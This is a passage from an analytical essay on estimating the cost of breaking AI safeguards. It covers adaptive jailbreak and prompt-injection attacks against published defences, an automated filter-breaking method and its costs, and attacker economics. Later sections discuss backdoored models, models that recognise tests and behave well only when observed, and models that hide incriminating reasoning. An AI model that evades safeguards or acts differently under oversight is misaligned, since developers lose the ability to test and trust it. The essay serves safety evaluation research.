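The company trains the chatbot on what the team found, nearly all of which came from family A. This raises the average for family A to 1,000 hours but leaves family B at 40. The team comes back with the same habits, and its rate is now

0.9 ÷ 1,000 + 0.1 ÷ 40 = 0.0034 breaches per hour,

or about 294 hours per breach.

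| Attacker | Average hours before the repair | Average hours after |
|---|---|---|
| The company's red team | 11 | 294 |
| Someone who uses only family B | 40 | 40 |
| The cheapest attacker | 10 | 40 |

The company can truthfully report that its red team now needs 27 times as long to break the chatbot, but by Schechter's definition the cost of breaking it has risen only fourfold. Pricing the team's average time at $200 an hour gives about $59,000, while the cheapest attacker pays $8,000.

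The repair was still worth making in this case. If family B had taken only 8 hours, the fastest attack would have taken 8 hours before and after the repair. The repair would then have added no security by Schechter's measure, though the team's average would still have risen more than sevenfold.

Lower bounds are subject to the same error. After the repair, the team has a 36 percent chance of working for 300 hours and finding nothing. The e/3 rule then gives a lower bound of 100 hours, which is correct for the team but two and a half times too high for someone who starts with family B. The team's average also depends on how it divides its time between the families. With an even split, its average on the same repaired chatbot would fall from 294 hours to 77.

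### Re-testing image classifiers

Image recognition researchers ran into this problem before chatbots were common. Someone can alter a picture so slightly that a person sees no difference, but the software misidentifies it. Many academics published defences against such pictures, along with tests in which the defences worked.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, re-tested nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. The standard attacks on image-recognition software repeatedly work out which small change to a picture will push the software furthest towards a mistake, then make that change. Seven of the nine defences hid or scrambled the information these attacks need, so the attacks failed even though pictures that fool the software still existed. Athalye and colleagues worked around the missing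 information and defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly. Under attack, four of the defended programs no longer identified any pictures correctly.

The other two defences trained the software on altered pictures. The better one, whose developers kept generating new attacks throughout training, still identified 47 percent of pictures correctly under attack, and Athalye and colleagues could not refute its developers' claims. So some measured gains are real, though Athalye and colleagues warned that this kind of training gives only limited protection against types of change not used in training. They also pointed out that a defender has to show that no attack can work, while a critic needs to find only one that does.

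The share of defences whose makers tested them with attacks adapted to that defence rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, still got past all 13 of the recent defences they chose. For most, they reduced accuracy to that of an undefended program. Some of the makers had tested with an attack that had beaten an earlier defence, without adapting the attack to their own.

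Athalye and colleagues had needed new techniques, but Tramèr and colleagues used only well-known ones. The estimated cost of breaking a defence can therefore fall sharply without any new technique, if the people who made the estimate applied existing tools badly. Tramèr and colleagues also found that no single strategy would have beaten all 13 defences, and concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated. They reached that conclusion in 2020, before AI models could write and refine attacks.

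Athalye and colleagues listed five symptoms of a defence that merely confuses the standard attacks, and cautioned that the list might not cover every case. Other researchers began to use the list as a test, treating a defence without the symptoms as sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that some defences that merely confuse the attacks don't show these symptoms, so passing the test proves little.

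### Twelve defences for language models

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 defences designed to stop jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but they had usually tested against a fixed set of old attacks or with an automated search not adjusted to the defence. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, they succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them.

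The MetaSecAlign paper reported an attack success rate of 2 percent on a standard benchmark for its model, which is trained to ignore injected instructions. Nasr and colleagues reached 96 percent against the same model, and 100 percent against Circuit Breakers, a method of training models to resist jailbreaks.

They also added several defences to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro running as an agent. They tried one fixed attack, then an automated search of up to 800 queries per scenario.

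| Defence | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive search succeeds | Median queries to succeed | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting, which marks the text to trust | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| PromptGuard, a filter | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Protect AI, a filter | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
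| MELON, which runs the task twice and compares | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
| PIGuard, a filter | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

MELON and PIGuard look unbreakable when tested with the fixed attack, but the search sometimes succeeded against both. MELON raised the median number of queries the search needed by about half, and PIGuard raised it by about three and a half times. These medians leave out scenarios where the search never succeeded, so the real increase is larger, especially for PIGuard. PIGuard also nearly halved the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed.

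Testing with a fixed attack can also make a defence look effective when the model would have resisted the attack anyway. OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini resisted the fixed attack every time with no defence added, but the search broke it in 75 percent of scenarios, with a median of 58 queries. A new filter tested on that model with only the fixed attack would have got a perfect score even if it did nothing.

Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing because they wanted to know whether each defence could be beaten at all, not how much beating it would cost. In their view, a defence that a cluster of graphics chips can break in 24 hours doesn't offer the kind of security that a cipher does. But a day on a cluster may cost more than a petty criminal will pay. The re-tests show that the published success rates are wrong, but they are weaker evidence that the defences are useless.

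In the human part of the study, more than 500 contest entrants attacked ten models and five of the defences without knowing which defence, if any, they faced. The top seven shared $14,600, in addition to the $200 awards for the shortest attacks. At least one entrant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both the entrants and the automated search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69 percent of them.

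The 100 percent success rate is for the crowd as a whole. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75 percent, and the other two did worse than the search. The comparison also favours the crowd because many people tried each scenario, while the search ran only once on each. Still, a company that relied on the search alone would have declared nearly a third of the scenarios safe when at least one entrant could break each of them.

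### New methods and old prices

In 2026, AISI researchers published an automated method that broke two of the best-defended commercial filter systems. One was Anthropic's, against which human attackers had fully succeeded only once in more than 3,700 hours. AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports that the method took about $330 and 660,000 queries to break Anthropic's filters, and about $210 and 800,000 queries to break the input filter on OpenAI's GPT-5.

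Breaking Anthropic's filters costs $330 only for someone who already has the working software, so that figure doesn't show that the cost fell from 3,700 hours of work to $330. In Yee's terms, the $330 is mostly X, the cost of running the attack, and leaves out D and E. AISI spent months developing the method, which would have cost about $96,000 if one person worked on it for three months at $200 an hour. AISI withheld the code and some of the details, and a researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce the method even with AISI's help. Three weeks would cost $24,000 at the same rate.

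The $330 also leaves out the cost of replacing banned accounts, because the companies had agreed not to ban the ones AISI used. AISI expects that ordinary accounts would soon have been closed. Suppose the filters flagged half of the 660,000 queries and the company closed an account after 100 flags. The attacker would need 3,300 accounts, which even at $2 each would cost $6,600, or 20 times the computing bill. AISI recommends that companies look for suspicious patterns across many queries, which would raise this part of the cost.

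However, an attacker has to invent a method only once. After AISI had its method, breaking a second company's filter cost only about another $210. The 3,700 hours of human testing could not have revealed this, because none of the testers had the method. Both companies have since built defences against it, so running it again would presumably cost more, but that would again be measuring a repair with the attack that prompted it.

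The companies checked AISI's results, and Anthropic agreed that the jailbreak would have met the standard in its bounty. Other claims have less evidence. In July 2026, for example, a claim circulated publicly that one jailbreak worked on all the leading models. Unless a developer or an independent evaluator reproduces that result, the claim should count as unconfirmed and isn't a reason to lower a cost estimate.

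A lack of confirmation is weak evidence that a claim to have found a cheap jailbreak is false. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with any concrete way to report jailbreaks. Their bounties require researchers to keep quiet, so a company and one researcher could know of a cheap universal jailbreak while public estimates of the cost stayed high.

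People may also disagree about whether something is a jailbreak. The security researcher Moussouris described the behaviour at issue in the June 2026 dispute over Claude Fable 5 as "the model working as intended" for cyberdefence, according to an Atlantic article that Willison quoted.

Two evaluators may have reached different results on the GPT-5.6 family of models. Penligent, a security vendor, reads OpenAI's system card as confirming that AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking requests. FAR.AI found none on GPT-5.6 Sol, but it did not use adaptive attacks, so both results could be correct.

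### Making a test harder to fit

A company can hire people who have never attacked its system. In the example of the two families, suppose each newcomer has a one-in-five chance of favouring family B. One newcomer will probably repeat the red team's search, but with ten there is an 89 percent chance that at least one favours family B. This works only if the newcomers' habits differ, and people who learned from the same public jailbreaks may overlook the same attacks.

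Results from fresh testers are also noisier. In the contest run by Nasr and colleagues, attempts on five of six models succeeded more often with the PromptGuard filter than without it. The filter is unlikely to have helped attackers, so the difference probably came from who tried each challenge and how much practice they had. With MELON, the success rate on one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 11.1 percent of attempts to 0.4 percent, or from about 9 attempts per success to 250. That is a large drop, but it comes from one scenario.

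Another remedy is to keep some attacks out of training and test the filter on them. If a company trains its filter on family A and it also gets better at stopping family B, it has probably learned something general. Two Anthropic papers report tests like this. *Constitutional Classifiers* tested its filters on kinds of jailbreak held back from training, and the filters held up well. *Constitutional Classifiers++* tested on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work had never gone into training.

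Such a test can still miss a family of attacks nobody has thought of. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the first filters cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 percent. Further testing found two broad categories of attack that still worked. The 7,000 exchanges also came from red-teamers who had not adapted their attacks to the new filters.

Researchers can weaken a held-back test by making choices based on its results. When Anthropic's researchers combined two filters, they picked the weighting that gave the lowest attack success rate on the test exchanges and reported that rate. The effect was probably small, because equal weighting did almost as well. But a team that made dozens of such choices would gradually fit its filter to the test.

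A defence can also look harder to break than it is if the testers don't know how it works. On one open model, the automated search succeeded 76 percent of the time without any knowledge of MELON, and 95 percent of the time once Nasr and colleagues gave it the full design. A test against uninformed attackers therefore partly measures how well the company keeps the design secret, and that protection disappears when somebody leaks the design or works it out. Nasr and colleagues recommend that companies give human red-teamers the details of any defence. Anthropic's bounty testers had a description of the system, so the hours they spent are a better measure of how hard it is to break.

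No test can include methods that don't exist yet, so an estimate should give the date and describe the attackers. "Thirty hours for the best of a group of bounty hunters, working in late 2025 without AISI's automated method" is less impressive than "thirty hours to break", but readers can tell from it when to stop trusting the figure. When a new method appears, the company can run it against the old version and publish the corrected estimate.

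Public standards need dates for the same reason. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI published version 1.0 of a minimum set of known attacks that leading models should withstand. Passing is worthwhile because criminals use known attacks too. But once developers train on those attacks, a pass is no longer good evidence of how a model would handle other kinds. FAR.AI will have to keep adding new ones.

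### One team, two models

Overfitting could inflate AISI's fortyfold rise in expert time, because its red team tells companies what it finds and helps them fix it. But there are also reasons to think the improvement is real. A good red team changes its methods when they stop working, and AISI's expert had to invent a new jailbreak for the second model. In the example, a team that moved entirely to family B after the repair would correctly measure 40 hours. The experts' growing skill would also make the measured rise smaller than the real one.

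However, both of AISI's times are only rough upper limits on how long it takes to break each model. The true time for the first model can't be much below ten minutes, but someone using a method AISI never tried might break the second in one hour instead of seven, which would make the true increase about sixfold. The second model is still harder to break for anyone who relies on methods AISI's team already knew, which probably includes most people who copy jailbreaks from the internet.

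Some models also resisted hundreds of attacks that FAR.AI had assembled, which makes it less likely that the companies' improvements are specific to AISI. But FAR.AI built those attacks mostly from public techniques, which the companies had also seen.

A better check would be to have a second team that has never reported flaws to the company attack both the old and new models. If the second team's time also rises about fortyfold, the improvement extends beyond AISI's methods. If it barely changes, the company has mostly learned to stop AISI. Half of the second team should start with the old model and half with the new one, because what they learn from the first model will save them time on the second. The company would also have to keep the old model available with its original safeguards unrepaired.

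## When is a system costly enough to break?

Even if a second team confirms that a model has become harder to break, the company still has to decide whether it is hard enough. Schechter's rule of thumb, that a system costing $1,000 to break is strong enough to protect $100, fails if the thief can spread the cost over ten or more thefts. That is often possible with packaged software, because a thief can use one flaw to rob the many organisations that install the same program.

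### A thief with many victims

In *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?* (2003), Schechter and Smith worked out what an exploit is worth to a thief who can use it repeatedly. Theft becomes unprofitable only when finding and using a flaw costs more than the exploit is worth.

They began with a thief who robs one victim after another. His income depends on five quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning |
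|---|---|
| L | The loot from a successful theft |
| f | The chance that an attack fails |
| c | The chance of conviction for each theft |
| F | The punishment, expressed in dollars |
| x | The chance that a theft exposes the exploit, so that the defenders repair the flaw |

Each theft brings him (1 − f)L − cF on average. He can then use the exploit again unless the theft exposed it, so the value V of the exploit is what he makes on this theft plus V again with probability 1 − x. Solving for V gives

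V = ((1 − f)L − cF) ÷ x.

Suppose a thief uses an exploit to steal $100 at a time. One attempt in five fails, each attempt carries a 1 percent chance of a punishment equivalent to losing $1,000, and 5 percent of attempts expose the exploit. The thief makes an average of $80 − $10, or $70, per attempt. The exploit lasts for 20 attempts on average, so it is worth $1,400 to him. A system that costs $1,000 to break therefore doesn't protect $100 from this thief.

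The defenders can deter the thief without making the flaw harder to find. If they double the chance of exposure to 10 percent, the exploit is worth $700 and he loses money. If they halve his chance of success instead, it is worth $600. Schechter and Smith argued that an organisation known for sharing what it learns about attacks is a less attractive target, because robbing it puts the thief's later thefts at risk.

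A thief can also automate the attack and rob many victims at once, before anyone can repair the flaw. The chance of exposure then no longer limits him. But each extra victim makes it more likely that somebody traces him and he loses everything he has taken. If every victim holds the same loot and adds the same risk, r, his expected profit from n victims is

nL × (1 − nr).

The thief's expected takings are highest, at about L/(4r), when he robs about n = 1/(2r) victims. With $100 of loot per victim and a risk of 0.1 percent each, he robs about 500 victims and expects to make $25,000. To deter him, a system that guards only $100 in each place would have to cost more than $25,000 to break. If each victim added a risk of 1 percent, he would stop at about 50 and expect $2,500. Schechter and Smith concluded that organisations should vary their defences, because a thief who has got past a standard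 defence takes on very little extra risk by attacking the next organisation that uses it.

They thought comparing the loot with the cost of breaking the system was fair for insiders, who typically commit one crime against one target. For everyone else, how costly the system must be to break also depends on the number of possible victims, the speed of repairs and the chance of punishment.

### One jailbreak, many users

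According to AI Frontiers, Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks, so at least some people who break AI safeguards resemble Schechter and Smith's thief. The loot is the value of the model's help, the punishment is usually the loss of an account, and exposure means the company notices and blocks the jailbreak.

Suppose a criminal uses a jailbreak, and each request brings help worth $4 on average but carries a 1 percent chance of losing an account that costs $100 to replace. Each request is then worth $3 on average. If each one also has a 1 percent chance of leading the company to block the jailbreak, the jailbreak will last for about 100 requests and be worth about $300. A criminal who spent 30 hours finding it would have earned about $10 an hour.

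Sharing the jailbreak doesn't increase this total if the company reacts at once, because a group just uses up the 100 requests sooner. But repairs take time, and if 1,000 people each send ten requests before the company blocks the jailbreak, they get 10,000 answers worth about $30,000, even though only one of them had to find it. The company should therefore compare the cost of finding a jailbreak with the combined gain of everyone who might receive it.

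Some jailbreaks also work on several companies' models, so they can still be used after one company repairs its own. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, a scoring scheme from an AI bug bounty programme, rates a jailbreak as more severe the more models and companies it affects. A company cannot repair downloaded copies of an open-weight model, so x is effectively zero for those copies, and a jailbreak keeps its value for as long as criminals can find uses for the model.

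### The cheapest model that will do

An attacker who finds one model hard to break can try another. FAR.AI makes this point in the subtitle of *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, where it argues that leading AI systems taken together are no safer than the weakest of them. FAR.AI's search broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. If either model can give an attacker the help she wants, it hardly matters to her whether breaking Claude Fable 5 costs $14,000 or $140,000.

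The subtitle is too pessimistic about tasks that the weaker models can't do. For any task, the relevant cost is that of breaking whichever capable model is cheapest to break. If only the two strongest models could help with a certain attack, the cost would depend on their safeguards. Once someone released an equally capable model for download, stronger safeguards on the closed models would do little to prevent that attack.

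Models differ enough for switching between them to matter. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in late 2026, compares 54 models by the chance that a single attempt gets past their safeguards against chemical or biological misuse. For chemical misuse, the chance was 1.4 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that open-weight models were generally more vulnerable to manipulation than closed ones, and that the safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure. An attacker who keeps trying therefore has better odds than these percentages suggest.

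### From red-team hours to expected harm

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a hypothetical developer could use a red team's results to estimate how much harm its model will cause. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. This one concerns novices, whom the paper defines as people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend.

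Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represent what an attacker would need to ask. Red-teamers then try to get useful answers, in any order they like, while the developer records how long each request takes them. This gives a curve for each red-teamer that relates hours spent to requests answered.

The developer measures account bans separately, since repeated bans would interrupt the red team's search. When a red-teamer does something that would have gotten her account banned, the developer tells her and adds time to her total. A different team finds out how much time to add by trying to get new accounts despite identity checks. If a new account took five hours to get and she would have lost ten accounts, her total would rise by 50 hours.

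The developer then combines the red team's hours with experts' estimates of how many people attempt the harm each year, how long they persist, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage a success does. Suppose an attacker would have needed r answers and could have used Q of them a day from an unprotected assistant. She would have finished in r ÷ Q days. With safeguards, the same progress takes

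r ÷ Q + E(r),

where E(r) is the time it takes to get r answers past the safeguards. Some attackers will give up before then.

For example, suppose safeguards force attackers to spend two months on evasion for every month of work, so three months of effort achieve what one month would have without them. The table shows invented chances of success for attackers willing to work for different lengths of time.

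| Time the attacker will spend | Share of attackers | Success without the assistant | Success with no safeguards | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 50% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 3 months | 40% | 0.1% | 5% | 1% |
| 12 months | 10% | 1% | 20% | 6% |
| Average | | 0.14% | 4.5% | 1.0% |

With ten attempts a year and $1 billion of damage per success, the assistant adds about $436 million of expected harm a year without safeguards and $86 million with them. Clymer and colleagues call this added risk "uplift".

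The developer deploys the assistant only if the added harm is below a threshold, T. Clymer and colleagues leave T as a variable, which could be a number of deaths or an amount of financial damage per year. A developer would have to set it by converting the risk levels in its own safety policy into numbers. The safeguards in the example would be good enough if T were $100 million, but not if it were $50 million. So no number of red-team hours is sufficient by itself. Safeguards that take a month to evade might deter nearly everyone from a minor fraud but be far too weak for a weapon that could kill thousands.

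The added risk also depends on the choice of baseline. If the comparison without the assistant includes other companies' models, and one of them already gives the same help with no safeguards, the baseline in the example rises from 0.14 to 4.5 percent. The developer could then remove its own safeguards and still report almost no added risk. If the other company reasoned the same way, neither would have a reason to protect its model, although together they would cause over $400 million of expected harm a year.

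### Repairs in the test and in use

Clymer and colleagues expect people to find and share new jailbreaks after release, so the developer they describe keeps its red team working. The red team can search the internet for jailbreaks and buy them on black markets. The developer also pays people who report jailbreaks, and buys any black-market jailbreak that a novice could afford. It uses the jailbreaks it has found to repair its safeguards every 24 hours.

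They admit that these repairs work differently in a test. A real attacker with a universal jailbreak might use only a few answers a day because she has other work to do, and the developer may block the jailbreak before she has asked for much more. But a red-teamer with the same jailbreak could run through the whole set of requests in an afternoon, which would make the safeguards look weaker than they are.

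Their solution is to repair the safeguards during the test every 24 hours or after a red-teamer gets a certain number of answers, whichever comes first. The example uses three answers, because the experts judge that a novice couldn't benefit from more in a day. If they are wrong, the test makes the attack look harder than it is. A real attacker who could use 30 answers on the first day would get all of them before the nightly repair, while the red-teamer would have lost her jailbreak after three.

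The chance of exposure, in Schechter and Smith's terms, may also be higher in the test than in use. Red-teamers hand in their successful answers, but criminals keep theirs secret, so in use the developer can repair only the jailbreaks that its filters detect or someone reports. Clymer and colleagues suggest measuring repairs separately when jailbreaks are rare, by making several variations of each jailbreak found and giving them to different red-teamers. This would provide more data on how well repairs work, but the developer would still know about every jailbreak.

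The developer also promises that if its risk estimates rise towards the threshold, it will bring the risk back down within a month by improving the safeguards or restricting access. Clymer and colleagues chose a month arbitrarily and checked it with a simulation in which a universal jailbreak suddenly made the safeguards useless. With their example settings, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, because attackers still needed time to do the rest of the work.

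The simulation assumes that a published jailbreak doesn't attract more attackers, which seems optimistic. Clymer and colleagues also acknowledge that their argument doesn't suit harms that take only a few days or a few requests. Hacking can be that fast. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours to break into AISI's hardest simulated network, so a month's delay could be far too long for a jailbreak that unlocked help with hacking.

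### Rating a jailbreak's severity

Companies that learn of several jailbreaks must decide which to repair first. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, released the first version of a common rating framework. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, compares it to CVSS, the scoring system that security teams use for ordinary software flaws. Kumari, in *Explained*, lists its four factors:

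| Factor | Question |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | What can a user get from the model that the safeguards had blocked? |
| Capability scope | How wide a range of tasks does this cover, and how powerful is the help? |
| Ease of deployment | How little work does it take to put the jailbreak to use? |
| Ease of discovery | How readily could somebody else come across the method and repeat it? |

The effort of discovery is therefore one of the factors, meaning the effort other people would need now. If someone spends 30 hours finding a jailbreak and then posts it online, everyone else can find it in minutes. The framework covers only jailbreaks that unlock help with hacking, and the Forum invited comments on it until 21 December 2026.

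Anthropic had published a similar draft when it made Claude Fable 5 available again after the US government's restrictions. It also has four factors, and its description of "discoverability" shows how a rating might account for effort. A jailbreak gets the full score if it is public or so easy to find that it might as well be. It gets zero if finding it takes months of specialist work, and it can also get zero if a trusted person has reported it in confidence. The draft doesn't make clear how to score a jailbreak that takes ten minutes to find but that only one trusted researcher has reported. It should probably get a high score, since the next person could find it just as quickly.

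Anthropic's draft gives a separate score to the effort of turning a known jailbreak into a working attack, much as Yee separated the hours spent finding a flaw from the hours spent using it. The draft adds the four scores to give a level from 0 to 4, with each level several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers may raise the level but not lower it. They may raise it, for example, because the company has no repair available soon, which in the thief's formula would mean a low chance of ending the jailbreak's use.

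A jailbreak with no capability gain gets the lowest level, whatever its other scores. Anthropic measures the gain against tools that attackers already have. Its example is a jailbreak that leads a model to find Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been severe then, but it gives attackers no new capability now that ordinary scanners detect the flaw. This is a sensible way to prioritize repairs, but a score can fall because attackers have more alternatives, not because the model has become safer.

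These frameworks rate jailbreaks that somebody has already found, so a company can't use them before release to decide whether an unbroken model's safeguards are hard enough to break. It would still need to estimate how much effort finding a jailbreak would take and how much harm that jailbreak would allow.

### Attackers who don't want money

Schechter and Smith assumed that thieves don't carry out attacks they expect to lose money on. They recognised that terrorists are different, because terrorists value the damage itself and probably believe they have less to lose if caught. Suppose an attack costs a terrorist $20,000, earns him nothing and does $1 billion of damage. The formula for thieves gives the exploit no value, so it predicts that he won't attack. A thief usually gains roughly what the victim loses, but the terrorist's gain is unrelated to the damage.

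Cost still matters to an attacker who isn't seeking profit, because he may be unable to pay it. The novice described by Clymer and colleagues has up to $30,000, so a jailbreak that cost $14,200 could leave him with more than half his money. The same price would be trivial for a state agency with a budget of $1 billion. A company that wants to stop attackers like these has to compare the money, time and skill an attack requires with what they have, rather than with what they could earn.

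Clymer and colleagues do this by replacing the thief's profit with the time an attacker is willing to spend. But experts have to guess how many attackers there are and how long they would persist, with few past cases to go on. In the example above, suppose 20 percent of attackers, instead of 10, would keep going for a year, and 30 percent, instead of 40, for three months. The added harm would rise from $86 million to $127 million a year, above the $100 million threshold, even though the red team's hours haven't changed.

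The person who searches for a failure may also mean no harm, like the contest entrants who compete out of curiosity or for reputation. If one of them publishes a universal jailbreak, a terrorist who could never have found it himself can use it for free until the company fixes it.

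## Do these measures apply when the AI itself is the risk?

So far the danger has come from people who want an AI system to fail and must search for an input that makes it fail. Their search costs time or money, so a high cost protects everyone else. In misalignment, the AI itself pursues something its makers did not intend. The input that triggers this may arrive during ordinary work, without anyone searching or paying for it.

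### Failures that cost nothing to find

Suppose a model fails badly on one input in 100 million, and each trial costs one cent. Finding a failure by trying random inputs takes 100 million trials on average, which costs $1 million, so a criminal who would gain $10,000 from it won't bother. But if customers send the model a billion inputs a day, it fails about ten times a day without anyone trying to make it fail, so the $1 million search cost doesn't prevent these failures.

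Testing the model until the risk is small would cost far more. Suppose the developer wants to be 95 percent confident that the model will fail less than once a year. By the rule of three, the developer would need to run as many tests as the model receives inputs in three years, with no failures. That is about 1.1 trillion tests, or $11 billion at a cent each.

These figures rely on the assumption that failures are scattered at random. But a misaligned model might behave well when a conversation looks like a test and badly when it looks like real work. The inputs that make it fail would then be the most common ones in real use, yet a tester could fail to send a single one, however much they spend.

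### Triggers that no search can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a search can also be hopeless when the failure is easy to cause. In their example, a bank hires a company to train a program that decides who gets a loan. The company adds a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key change the program's decision. The key holder alters an application very slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount requested, and the program approves it. On other applications it behaves like a program without a backdoor, so the bank's tests find nothing wrong.

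One way to build such a backdoor is with a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The program changes its decision if an application contains a valid hidden signature. A tester who can only send applications and read the decisions would have to forge a signature to trigger the backdoor. Designers commonly aim to make forgery take about 2¹²⁸ steps, or around 10¹⁹ years at a trillion steps a second. Seeing some signed applications doesn't help the tester make a new one.

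A tester who can read the program might notice the signature check. For two simple types of neural network, Goldwasser and colleagues therefore described backdoors that stay hidden even from someone who has the whole network and its training data. The company trains the network honestly but rigs the random numbers used in training. Telling these from truly random numbers would require solving problems that cryptographers believe no computer can solve in a reasonable time. The proof depends on that belief and doesn't cover the large networks behind chatbots.

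The key holder can make the backdoored program fail for almost nothing, so its cost to break under Schechter's definition is close to zero. Any estimate based on failed searches would be far too high, because red-team hours, unclaimed prizes and millions of queries would give the same results for this program as for one without a backdoor.

People plant and use this kind of backdoor, so it is partly a case of misuse. But the trigger can also be something like a date or a news event, and then the model would fail without an attacker setting it off.

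How hard a trigger can be to find depends on how it got into the model. Attackers often plant one by adding training examples that pair the trigger with the bad behaviour. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that a trigger planted only through the labels on such examples can't have the protection of a cryptographic key. If a model can learn to recognise the trigger from the examples, a defender with as many examples can repeat the training run and learn it too. If the trigger is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker can't plant it this way. In Kaneko's tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, the attacker and the defender both succeeded when the key was simple, and neither did better than chance when it was cryptographically hard.

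This suggests that ordinary training is unlikely to produce a cryptographically hidden trigger by accident, because the model would have to learn the trigger from data too. However, the defender in Kaneko's proof already has examples of the trigger. Someone searching for an unknown failure has none, so even a trigger that is easy to learn can be absent from every test they run.

### Models that recognise a test

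A model may not need a planted trigger if it can tell tests from real use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites evidence that leading models can distinguish test transcripts from real-use transcripts much better than chance. Researchers can also detect the difference in a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes an input.

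Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test and misbehaves on 1 percent of the inputs it takes for real use. If it recognises 99 percent of tests, only about ten tests in 1,000 can expose the misbehaviour, and the model has a 90 percent chance of passing all 1,000. If it does, a tester who applied the rule of three would conclude that it fails less than 0.3 percent of the time, when the true rate in use is 1 percent.

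If a model recognises a fraction a of n tests, only the other n × (1 − a) count. The table shows what 1,000 tests without a failure would then prove.

| Share of tests recognised | Tests that count | Highest failure rate in use that fits the result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 50% | 500 | 0.6% |
| 90% | 100 | 3% |
| 99% | 10 | 26% |
| All | 0 | 100% |

At 99 percent, the developer pays for 100 tests to get one that counts, and at 100 percent, this kind of testing gives no information about behaviour in use.

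The table is based on the assumption that recognising a test always makes the model behave well, but the evidence on that conflicts. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, 2026) found that a model's remarks about being tested had little effect on its answers, at least in open-weight reasoning models. Aranguri and Bloom found that models that make such remarks tend to behave more safely, and that in one model, Kimi K2.5, the awareness itself raised the refusal rate on a safety benchmark. The discount could therefore be large for one model and close to zero for another, so developers have to measure it for each.

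Researchers usually measure a model's awareness of being tested by having another AI read the model's written reasoning and count the remarks about being tested, as *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) explains. The count misses any awareness that the model doesn't put into words. In one experiment reviewed in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, researchers trained models on documents describing how evaluations work. The models then scored as safer without mentioning that they were being tested.

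The count also depends on how the developer trained the model. Researchers who followed the open model OLMo-3 through its training found almost no such remarks at first. Training on example answers increased them, training on people's preferences between answers reduced them, and reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results, increased them again. Extending only this last stage roughly doubled them. A low count could therefore mean that training has suppressed the remarks without removing the ability.

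Written reasoning may also be getting less informative. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model has more control over its reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it.

### Why searching can still help

Counting attempts suits misalignment better than misuse in one respect. The rule of three requires a random sample, and a developer can sample its customers' ordinary requests more easily than the inputs future attackers will invent. If a developer replays a random sample of real tasks and the model can't detect the replay, the share of failures directly estimates how often the model will fail in use.

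OpenAI did something similar, using more than 54,000 of its own staff's coding tasks to simulate how Astra would behave. Its monitoring flagged Astra for serious misaligned behaviour about half as often as it flagged Sol. By the rule of three, even zero failures on that many tasks couldn't rule out a failure rate of one in 18,000, so the method suits common failures better than very rare ones.

Red teams can look for rarer failures because their inputs are more likely to cause failures than those of ordinary customers. A model that withstands many hours of deliberate attack has probably passed a harder test than a day of normal use, at least for the kinds of failure the attackers tried to cause.

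*Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, reports how long such attacks took. The researchers used a program that continues stories and built a filter to block any continuation in which a character got hurt. Contractors looked for harmful continuations that the filter would let through, and the researchers trained it on those examples. Some contractors had a tool that showed which words mattered most to the filter and suggested replacements. The table gives the average time to find a failure.

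| | Before training on attacks | After training on attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

Random testing could not have shown this difference. Ziegler and colleagues also ran four versions of the filter on about 100,000 ordinary continuations, of which 2,447 contained an injury. Each version missed two or three of those. To detect a halving of such a low miss rate, they would have needed nearly 60,000 continuations with injuries, which would have meant labelling more than two million continuations in total.

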